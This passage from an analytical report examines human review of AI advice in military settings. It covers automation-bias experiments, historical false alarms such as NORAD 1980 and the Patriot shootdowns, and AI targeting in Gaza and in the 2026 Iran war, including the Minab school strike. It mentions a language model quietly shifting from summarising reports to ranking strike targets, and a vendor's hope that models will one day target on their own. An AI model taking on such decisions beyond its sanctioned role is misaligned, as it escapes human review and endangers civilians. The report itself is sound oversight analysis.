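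The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. That would be true in a headquarters where the label was accurate, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. People who adjust their trust to such labels are also easier to mislead with inaccurate ones.

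The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds and civilians in about 45 percent, and conclude that people discounted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many rounds in which participants had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to change it.

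### Time pressure, explanations and repeated use

Doctors have taken part in many more of these experiments than soldiers have. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews the research for nuclear regulators who may soon use AI to check safety documents. In one large randomised study across 13 American states, clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Advice from an accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. If clinicians received a mixture of the two, roughly three-quarters of the advice would have to come from the accurate model for them to be as accurate as they were without AI.

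Having the biased model explain its answers made little difference. Accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement from explanations could have been due to chance. This matters for military software because developers often offer explanations as a solution to opacity. An explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes wrong answers easier to recognize, and a fluent explanation can make them more convincing.

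Ignoring AI advice to avoid automation bias can also lead to more mistakes. Stein cites a trial in which advice from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy in assessing chest pain from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in pathology. Participants moved their estimates further towards the AI's suggestion when they were short of time, and wrong suggestions then appeared to do more damage. But haste also seemed to harm their work less with the AI than without it. Automation bias was not the main bias the experiment found. The results suggest that, in a warning centre, the quality of the AI and the officer's ability to doubt it matter more under a deadline.

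There is less evidence about the effects of months of use. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Stein argues that reviewers who rarely see an error learn that checking is usually a waste of time, and may start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. The typical cadet finished the aircraft survey in 12 minutes, which is too little time to develop such a habit.

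*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) discusses a stronger claim by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a model that makes half as many errors is more dangerous only if its users' attention falls enough to outweigh the gain. That can happen, but whether it does depends on how often users catch errors, which has to be measured.

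### Tabletop exercises and wargames

Nuclear crises are much harder to study this way, because few people have the relevant experience and there is rarely an agreed right answer. The European Leadership Network's 2023 workshops, on which Saltini based her framework, included two tabletop exercises. Analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from industry worked through crises in which they believed an adversary had built AI into its nuclear command system or was using AI-enhanced tools.

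Many participants chose traditional systems over AI, both for early warning and for analysing data. Saltini links this to information overload, since AI added to the data leaders had to absorb and people under pressure fell back on simpler sources. Participants also trusted AI advice more when it fitted what they already believed. A recommendation to attack would persuade a leader already inclined to attack, but a cautious leader would dismiss it. Younger participants seemed more willing to trust the AI.

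Participants also wanted a separate early-warning system that did not depend on the same AI data. This follows the principle of redundancy with independent sensors. It would also help with selective trust, because a leader can dismiss a second opinion from the same software more easily than an empty radar screen.

The network ran another simulated crisis for the report *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, February 2026). Groups played three rounds of the same scenario. In the first, they worked with ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. In the second, they also faced deepfakes, cyber disruption and false information generated by AI. In the third, software warned them of points where bias might affect their decision, without recommending what to do.

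Participants again trusted the AI selectively. One said of its output, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." Groups were more likely to set aside output that contradicted them than to explore it, and few described stopping to ask what the model assumed or how they would notice an error in it. Graphs and confidence intervals made the output look credible even when its logic was unclear. Participants thought such displays could also change the pace of a discussion by drawing everyone's attention at a particular moment.

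Both exercises were exploratory and involved small groups of experts. They produced observations and reflections, but neither measured how often anyone accepted a wrong recommendation. The 2026 exercise also can't show whether the bias warnings worked. Every group received them in the third round, after playing the same scenario twice, so any improvement could have come from practice. The exercises are still useful for choosing what to test next. For example, an experimenter could give the same AI recommendation to groups that lean towards attack and groups that lean towards restraint, and count how many in each accept it.

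Wargames that compare people with models in the same crisis do not show what people do when a model advises them. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts, which is a reason not to let a model replace the experts. But experts advised by a model might restrain it, or its advice might make them bolder. Finding out would require three sets of teams playing the same game: people alone, models alone, and people with a model's advice. Payne's nuclear games had no human players, so they do not show which would happen.

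### Comparing the remedies

Militaries could try to improve the human check in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | Evidence in favour | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training with deliberate machine failures | Reduces over-reliance in aviation | Does not eliminate it |
| Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer | Research favours designs that make users verify independently | Takes back much of the time the AI saves |
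| Slower procedures | People relied less on AI in pathology when they had more time | Clinicians followed bad advice even without normal time pressure |
| Rotating reviewers | Could interrupt habits that build up over months | The case rests mainly on reasoning |
| Adding a second reviewer | More chances to notice an error | Teams did no better than individuals in one experiment |
| Personal accountability | Reduced both missed problems and acceptance of bad advice | Formal compliance with a procedure did not have the same effect |

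Training has the best support, but its benefit depends on what it includes. Stein reports that pilots benefit most when the automation fails during training, and less when an instructor only tells them it might. For image analysts, this would mean practising on labels that include real mistakes by the model they use, such as buses it has labelled as launchers in snowy images.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, add that users need to know how a model's mistakes differ from human ones. They describe a model that was asked about a surgeon and a boy. The question stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because it had learned a well-known riddle with that answer. A reviewer who expects only the mistakes a tired colleague might make could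 easily miss one like this. Stadelmann et al. propose laboratories in which a military team and its AI train together and adapt to each other. The proposal is sensible but comes without trial results.

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's makes it harder for them to copy the AI without noticing. Both aircraft experiments used this order in every round, so we can't tell from them how much it helps. Some participants still gave up correct answers. The software also saves almost no time if an analyst has to study all 1,000 pictures before seeing any labels. A headquarters could reserve the procedure for recommendations that might lead to a strike and let analysts see the labels first when they sort routine images.

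More time is useful only if the reviewer can also open the raw sensor data and look for contradictory evidence. The disputed reports about review times in Gaza are therefore not enough to judge how effective the reviews were.

The evidence on teams suggests that extra signatures are an unreliable safeguard. In the experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag, which fits Sagan's worry about shirking. The evidence on accountability better supports making one named officer responsible for verifying a particular fact, such as whether a building is still in use, than asking five officers to approve the whole list.

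Remedies for under-reliance have had less attention. Telling officers to be sceptical could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so a trial should count both kinds of mistake. A record of how the model has performed in particular conditions might reduce both by showing an analyst when to trust the model and when to check its output more carefully.

Whatever remedy a headquarters chooses, it can measure the result by planting known errors among the AI's recommendations during exercises. If officers catch 40 out of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. That range is wide, but the test is precise enough to identify a reviewer who approves nearly everything. Repeating it after six months would show whether familiarity had made the officers less careful.

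### From the laboratory to a command post

The experiments show convincingly that people sometimes give up a correct answer because a machine disagrees. Members of the public, clinicians and pilots all do this, although Stein reports that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices. We know much less about how often it happens outside the experiments, so using the cadets' 8.3 percent in an event tree as the error rate of a missile-warning crew would be a mistake.

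Members of a real crew know their equipment, have seen it fail and can check with another radar station. They have also practised their task for months, while the survey participants had five rounds. If skill explains most of the difference between cadets and civilians, an experienced crew should do better than either group.

In the aircraft experiments, half of the advice was wrong. An officer using a good operational system might approve hundreds of correct recommendations before receiving a wrong one, and would have much less reason to expect it. Real reviewers may therefore be less alert than the laboratory results suggest.

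Danger could make officers more or less likely to rely on AI advice. An officer who fears bombing civilians may check again, while one who fears an incoming missile may trust whatever gives the fastest answer. Asking officers in advance what they would do is unlikely to settle this. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so in a simulator. Trained Patriot missile crews also acted on wrong classifications in Iraq in 2003, with fatal results.

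How far the aircraft experiments apply also depends on the task. Pfaff, of the U.S. Army War College, points out that an operator can in principle verify whether a machine has identified a vehicle correctly, but cannot verify a forecast of what an enemy will do. Even the best available plan can fail. The experiments are therefore most relevant to sorting images and much less relevant to recommending a strategy, where there may be no clear error for the reviewer to catch.

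The experiments also don't test whether people catch targets that the software misses. Participants always saw an aircraft and an answer to accept or reject, but an analyst may never see a picture that the software has set aside. To test this, an experimenter would have to put pictures of launchers among the discarded ones and count how many the participants went back and found.

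## Past false alarms and accidents with automated weapons

The aircraft experiments put no lives at risk, but inquiries into real-world false alarms and shootdowns record what trained crews did when their screens showed incoming missiles. These systems used ordinary circuits and rule-based software, not AI in today's sense, so the inquiries can't be used to estimate how often a learned model fails. They do show how a wrong output passes through a decision chain and which checks stop it.

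### Test data on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, but there were none. Engineers had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. The declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that NORAD never established that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape, which press reports gave as the cause. Its commander was unsure whether to blame a person, a computer or both, and nobody could reproduce the failure.

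The false attack was convincing because the software had imitated a real one. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the false attack also appeared at four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch. The posts were NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's back-up centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. But their agreement was very little evidence of a real attack, because NORAD's computers supplied the false data to all four.

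Ten fighters took off, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The satellite data could expose the error because it did not depend on the test software.

NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm, but the request failed for lack of money. It got a separate test centre after the alarm, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

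### A faulty chip in a communications device

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in a multiplexer, a device that formatted NORAD's results as messages. The failure randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

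Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, reconstructed the false alert of June 3, 1980 for the Senate. At about 2:26 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the SAC duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, a Pentagon screen showed submarine-launched ones.

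Within minutes, officers at all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the reported attacks differed from post to post. The Pentagon duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference has its own checklist, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

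Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false attack warning recurred, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

Most of NORAD's repairs were to the equipment and procedures around the chip. Engineers changed the line-check message so it no longer resembled an attack warning. They added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data, and a display that let NORAD's staff see what NORAD was sending, which they previously could not. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

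### Five missiles in 1983

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported them as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he didn't fully trust the system. Ground radars never confirmed the launches, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so Petrov had to decide before they could confirm or rule out an attack. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

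The political climate made this alarm more dangerous than the 1980 ones. Since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman (National Security Archive, 2018). Some senior Soviet officials feared in 1983 that the West would attack first. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, it would have reached people who already half expected an attack.

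Petrov's reasoning would not have worked in the 1979 false alarm, when the number of missiles was what an officer would expect in a real attack. Rejecting a realistic warning requires evidence from another source, because common sense can only rule out warnings that look odd.

### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. That March, the computer of a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile as it descended on its return to base. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing its two crew members.

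The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why several checks that should have prevented this accident did not. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which an aircraft answers a radio signal to show which side it is on.

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification by flight path | The criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was known to have |
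| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Procedure for aircraft without IFF | The Tornado's crew had to know that their IFF had failed |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | They had about a minute, and their training told them to fire early and trust the system |

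Some of these failures were linked. The missing communications equipment left the crew without information about the wider situation, and the British inquiry thought it might also explain why the codes had not arrived. The crew also had little time to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Both accounts can be right, but a reader of only the American summary might repair the transponder and leave Patriot's over-broad criteria in place.

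On April 2, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled its path as a missile track. A second battery then made the same mistake. Each unit's report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Because both batteries used the same kind of system to track the same aircraft, the second report was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

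The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

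Those figures are a real example of the base-rate problem in the launcher detector. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights, but Breaking Defense reports that two of its 11 launches hit allied aircraft. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its areas, with at least eight successes, so the board could fairly call its missile defence a "substantial success" in the report that also explained the deaths.

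Some of the incidents happened even with a human in the loop. The system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and a person did, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. The Tornado inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. NORAD's officers had much more practice with false alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences, almost seven a day, about detections and sensor changes that posed no threat. The outcomes probably differed partly because of this practice and partly because the Patriot crew had far less time.

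### The Navy's Aegis

Aegis, the U.S. Navy's ship-based air-defence system, and Patriot can both identify a target and fire without human action, and both let a person stop the engagement. CSET reports that Aegis crews can switch on separate automatic rules for querying a track's IFF, assigning the track an identity or removing clutter from the screen. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. CSET concludes that training and doctrine can lead two organisations to use similar technology very differently, and can build in automation bias.

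This supports assessing a system together with the organisation that runs it, but doesn't show that Aegis is safer. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit a second. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic. A fair comparison would need a count of the friendly and civilian aircraft that came within range of each system, and nobody has published one.

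### A low-stakes part with a high-stakes error

The 1980 alarms are a difficult case for any scheme that ranks tasks by their usual purpose. Hruby and Miller put reliable communication at the bottom of their risk scale, and Saltini put monitoring system health in her lowest level of impact. NORAD's line-check message did both jobs, but it set off the alarms by arriving on time with the wrong number in it. If it had failed to arrive, an engineer would have checked the line and little else would have happened.

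GAO called the communications segment the "single most critical element" of NORAD's computer system because everything passed through it. The test software of 1979 was an even less obvious danger than the communications segment, because it was not supposed to be part of the warning chain.

This is compatible with grading by use, but the grade has to reflect the worst thing a recipient might do with a wrong output, as well as what happens when the output is late or missing. By that test, the multiplexer supplied information for a critical decision, which would give it the second-highest index under the American safety standard even with independent back-ups. But to grade it that way, an engineer would have had to realise that a message meant to carry no information could be read as a warning.

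AI systems that handle messages can usefully be divided by whether they can change the content. Software that only chooses between a satellite link and a cable can delay or lose a sealed message, but software that also summarises or reformats messages can introduce a false report of an attack. A headquarters can keep routing software at a low risk grade by adding to every message a code that reveals any alteration, as NORAD did after 1980. Software that summarises or reformats messages belongs with the early-warning equipment, however it is labelled in the budget.

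### How much the cases prove

Past cases are very useful for identifying pathways to failure. An analyst drawing an event tree in 1979 could easily have started with the satellites and radars and left out the line check. The June 1980 incident showed that the line check belongs in the tree, regardless of how often chips fail.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about overall safety from the same false alarms. Hart and Goldwater judged that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machine's error, but GAO wrote that the false messages of 1979 and 1980 had nearly caused an international crisis. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, whose work on redundancy grew out of such incidents, replied that a Soviet missile test or a political crisis at the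 same moment could have made officers more nervous. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading towards the United States.

Between October 1979 and June 1980, four alarms reached a threat assessment conference, and officers resolved all four correctly. By the formula for clean records, four successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in two. These cases show that the checks can work, but there are far too few of them to establish how reliable the checks are.

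The record is also incomplete and biased towards dramatic events. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment, though its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of a smaller false alarm in May 1980 until 2012. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. The story of Petrov comes mostly from participants' recollections, which became public in the 1990s, and there is no Soviet equivalent of the Senate report to check them against.

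Sources disagree about the date of the best-known American anecdote. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that a call about the 1979 false alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Kimball (2019) dates the call to June 3, 1980. The later date fits better, since the 1979 alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

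Researchers also disagree about where such accidents begin. Sagan treats the NORAD alarms as "normal accidents", which complex and tightly connected systems will eventually produce. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy software, especially on contractors who hear from users only when it is too late to change the design. Its best example is a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. A timing error had grown while the battery's computer ran for a long time without a restart. The accident is hard to call inevitable, because engineers knew about the error and had written a patch. They gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

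### What carries over to learned models

Separate sensor data is at least as valuable when the warning comes from a learned model, and probably more valuable. A trained officer can recognise the nonsense produced by a broken chip that writes random twos. A learned model tends to produce output that resembles its training examples, so a false attack warning from it is more likely to look like the realistic alarm of 1979 than the garbled one of 1980.

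AI could also remove the check that worked in 1980, when SAC officers could compare NORAD's report with data that came straight from the satellites. If a model combined all the sensor data into one assessment, officers would have no separate data to compare it with.

Operators may also lose the habit of rejecting false alarms, because a better model would filter out most of the harmless detections that kept NORAD's officers in practice.

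Repairs to the model itself carry over least from these older systems to AI. The British inquiry could identify the Patriot's criteria and recommend tighter ones based on the missiles Iraq actually had. A neural network has no list of criteria to edit. Engineers can retrain it on more pictures of descending Tornados, but CSET warns in a brief on AI and escalation that fixing one weakness in an AI system may worsen another. Changes outside the model are more promising. A clearer message format, or a rule that an officer must look at the raw data first, works the same way whether the error comes from a chip or a neural network.

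The 1991 Patriot failure suggests that if soldiers will keep a language model open in one continuous session for three weeks, testers should do the same. The Patriot's timing error grew the longer the system ran, so a series of ten-minute trials would have missed it.

Hart and Goldwater also asked whether NORAD's officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with false data. An enemy who can tamper with a model's input could deliberately cause several obvious false alarms, then attack while officers are still looking for the fault. CSET warns that leaders who discover such tampering during a crisis may instead doubt that their other systems still work, and decide to escalate while they can.

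## AI targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown examined each check involved in the accident. Neither Israel nor the United States has published anything comparable about the AI that helped choose targets in Gaza and Iran. Public knowledge comes from official statements, named experts and anonymous insiders. Officials know the most but have the strongest reasons to leave things out. The insiders may have used the systems themselves, but readers can't check who they are or what they saw. Most of the named experts were not present when the systems were used.

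### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military has acknowledged using the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack. The military said on its website in November 2023 that the software extracts intelligence automatically and passes a recommendation to an analyst, who is supposed to identify the target separately. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that intelligence staff had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

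Lavender reportedly picks out people as targets instead of buildings, and almost everything known about it comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the accounts of six intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 of them. The army checked several hundred of the marked names by hand and found about 10 percent of them wrong. It then allowed staff to rely on the list without checking the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

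If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A sample of 300 names would give a range of roughly 2,500 to 5,000. The figure also applies to only one setting of the software. The officers said the number of suspects depended on how broadly their superiors defined a militant, and a broader definition added police officers and civil defence workers.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours at five minutes each. But a reviewer who only confirms that the target is a man can catch only the mistakes where the target is a woman, and would always approve a male teacher who has the same name as a militant.

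The military denied the central claim, saying it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. This denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier lecture, given at Tel Aviv University in 2023 by an officer introduced as Colonel Yoav, who led AI work at the intelligence agency Unit 8200. He described a machine-learning tool that started from known militants and ranked other people by their resemblance to them, though he added that people made the decisions.

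It is fairly well established that Israel has had software that helps find suspected militants, but the error rate and the 20-second figure are much less certain. *The Guardian* published the same six accounts on the same day, which makes the story look more widely confirmed than it is.

### Maven and Claude

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It succeeded Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage for militant hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) draws on a public talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to explain how the newer system covers most of the targeting chain. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. When a commander selects a target, Maven identifies the unit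 best placed to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a weapon. The commander can then order the strike from the same screen.

Palantir added Anthropic's model Claude to Maven in late 2024, and accounts of its role differ. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could read the damage reports and write a new list within minutes. Kane and Chaudhry write that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents and Maven suggests the targets.

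Both versions may be partly true, because a summary used to produce a ranking affects that ranking. The difference matters a great deal to a risk assessment, because condensing background reading is near the bottom of the ladder of tasks and writing the list a commander works through is near the top.

The Iran war began on February 28, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry put the first day's output at roughly 1,000 targets, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) counts more than 1,000 targets actually struck in that time. Strikes totaled 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to a book about Project Maven cited by Kane and Chaudhry, the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

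None of these figures measures accuracy, and the available accuracy data are old. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then. The data also concern image recognition, not lists that Claude helped write, and don't separate misses from false alarms.

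Even at 60 percent accuracy, Maven could find more targets than human analysts because it can examine more images. If analysts have time to check 1,000 objects and are 84 percent accurate, they identify 840 correctly and misidentify 160. If Maven checks 10,000 in that time, it identifies 6,000 correctly and misidentifies 4,000. Whether that is an improvement depends almost entirely on what happens to the 4,000 objects Maven misidentifies.

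### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, named at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only participant in the war known to have Tomahawks.

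The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that it was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told the *New York Times* that Central Command officers had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. By the day of the strike, the record had been out of date for roughly ten years or more.

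Evidence that the Minab site was a school was easy to find. Airwars collects reports of painted walls visible from space by 2018, playground markings, a school website with years of photographs and an entry in a local business directory. Officials told Bloomberg that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes (summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath, 2026), but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database.

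People disagree more about the part AI played.

| Who | Kind of source | Account of AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, March | Official | No comment while the inquiry was under way |
| Officials quoted by the *New York Times*, March | Anonymous | New technology was unlikely to be the cause; human error in wartime |
| Albergotti's sources, March | Mostly anonymous | Analysts missed changes that AI could have caught |
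| People involved in the inquiry, quoted by Bloomberg, September | Anonymous | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much |
| David Petraeus, retired general, October | Named, outside the inquiry | AI helped with targeting, but he believes a person made the final decision |

The first row comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and the last two from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

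Most of these accounts can be true together. People failed to update a record, Maven used the outdated record to put the site on a list for the first day, and staff then treated the recommendation as if someone had checked it. The September account of AI's role probably deserves more weight than the March ones. The formal inquiry was due to interview planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026), and this work had hardly begun in March. But the September sources are anonymous too, and the inquiry's findings remain unpublished. AI most likely helped the error go uncorrected but did not create it. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* adds that Claude in particular does not seem to have been decisive.

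The review process should have offered several chances to stop the strike. According to Albergotti's sources, analysts add a target of this kind to a list that US Central Command has built up over decades, and military lawyers examine the list. Reviewers look at the target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison, and a reviewer whose file labeled the target a naval base had little reason to.

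This was what redundancy researchers call a common-cause failure. The lawyers, the late reviewers and Maven all depended on the same record, so three checks gave little more protection than one. Central Command had a team assigned to look for civilians whom the targeting file had missed. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, drawing on Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, reports that cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike.

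The official position has hardly changed. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported. That description is hard to reconcile with a wall that had stood for a decade. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the attack was a war crime. A White House spokesperson promised a full report in March, according to Amnesty International USA (2026), but the Pentagon had not released one by November 26.

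### Less time for each target

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony was a warning rather than a measurement, but simple arithmetic supports it. If 20 officers each review targets for 12 hours a day, they have 144 minutes per target for 100 targets a day, about 14 minutes for 1,000, and less than three for 5,000.

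Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". He gave no figure, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published one. But many of the first day's targets had been on Central Command's list for years, so people had plenty of time to check them, though Minab shows that they could still fail to.

Speed is probably more dangerous later in a war. Sources quoted by Axios said Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon in July that the target list for Iran was mostly exhausted. New targets then have to come from fresh intelligence, without years of review, and software that refills the list in minutes puts all the pressure on the people who approve it.

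A commander can use AI to speed up targeting and still leave time for careful review. If Maven cuts the preparation of a target file from five hours to five minutes, the command could add an hour of review and still save almost four hours. It could also set a minimum review time and approve no more targets a day than its staff can handle. Either rule would mean fewer strikes, which is presumably why a command under pressure would be tempted to drop it.

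### From summaries to target lists

When the military wants an ordinary program to do a new job, somebody has to buy, install or rewrite software, which gives officials an occasion to assess the risk. A language model needs only a new request. An analyst might ask it on Monday to summarise 40 reports about a port, on Tuesday to say which buildings in the reports are command posts, and on Wednesday to rank those buildings. The model is then recommending targets, although nobody has installed anything or signed a new contract. If it leaves out a line about a school next to the port, the commander won't see that reason not to strike.

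American rules do little to catch this movement. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons rather than the software that advises people, and NSPM-11 removed the high-impact category that might have triggered a new assessment. If Maven's users did begin making target lists with Claude, it is not publicly known whether anyone reassessed it first. The pressure for such movement is likely to grow. According to Albergotti's sources, Palantir expects language models to take on more of the planning and perhaps, one day, to make targeting decisions on their own.

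Maven's operators could detect drift in how the model is used by logging users' requests. If users ask it to name or rank targets in 1 of every 1,000 requests in March and 1 in 20 in June, its use has changed and it needs new tests. The operators could also block such requests until the tests are complete, which is better than discovering the change in an inquiry.

### One screen instead of eight

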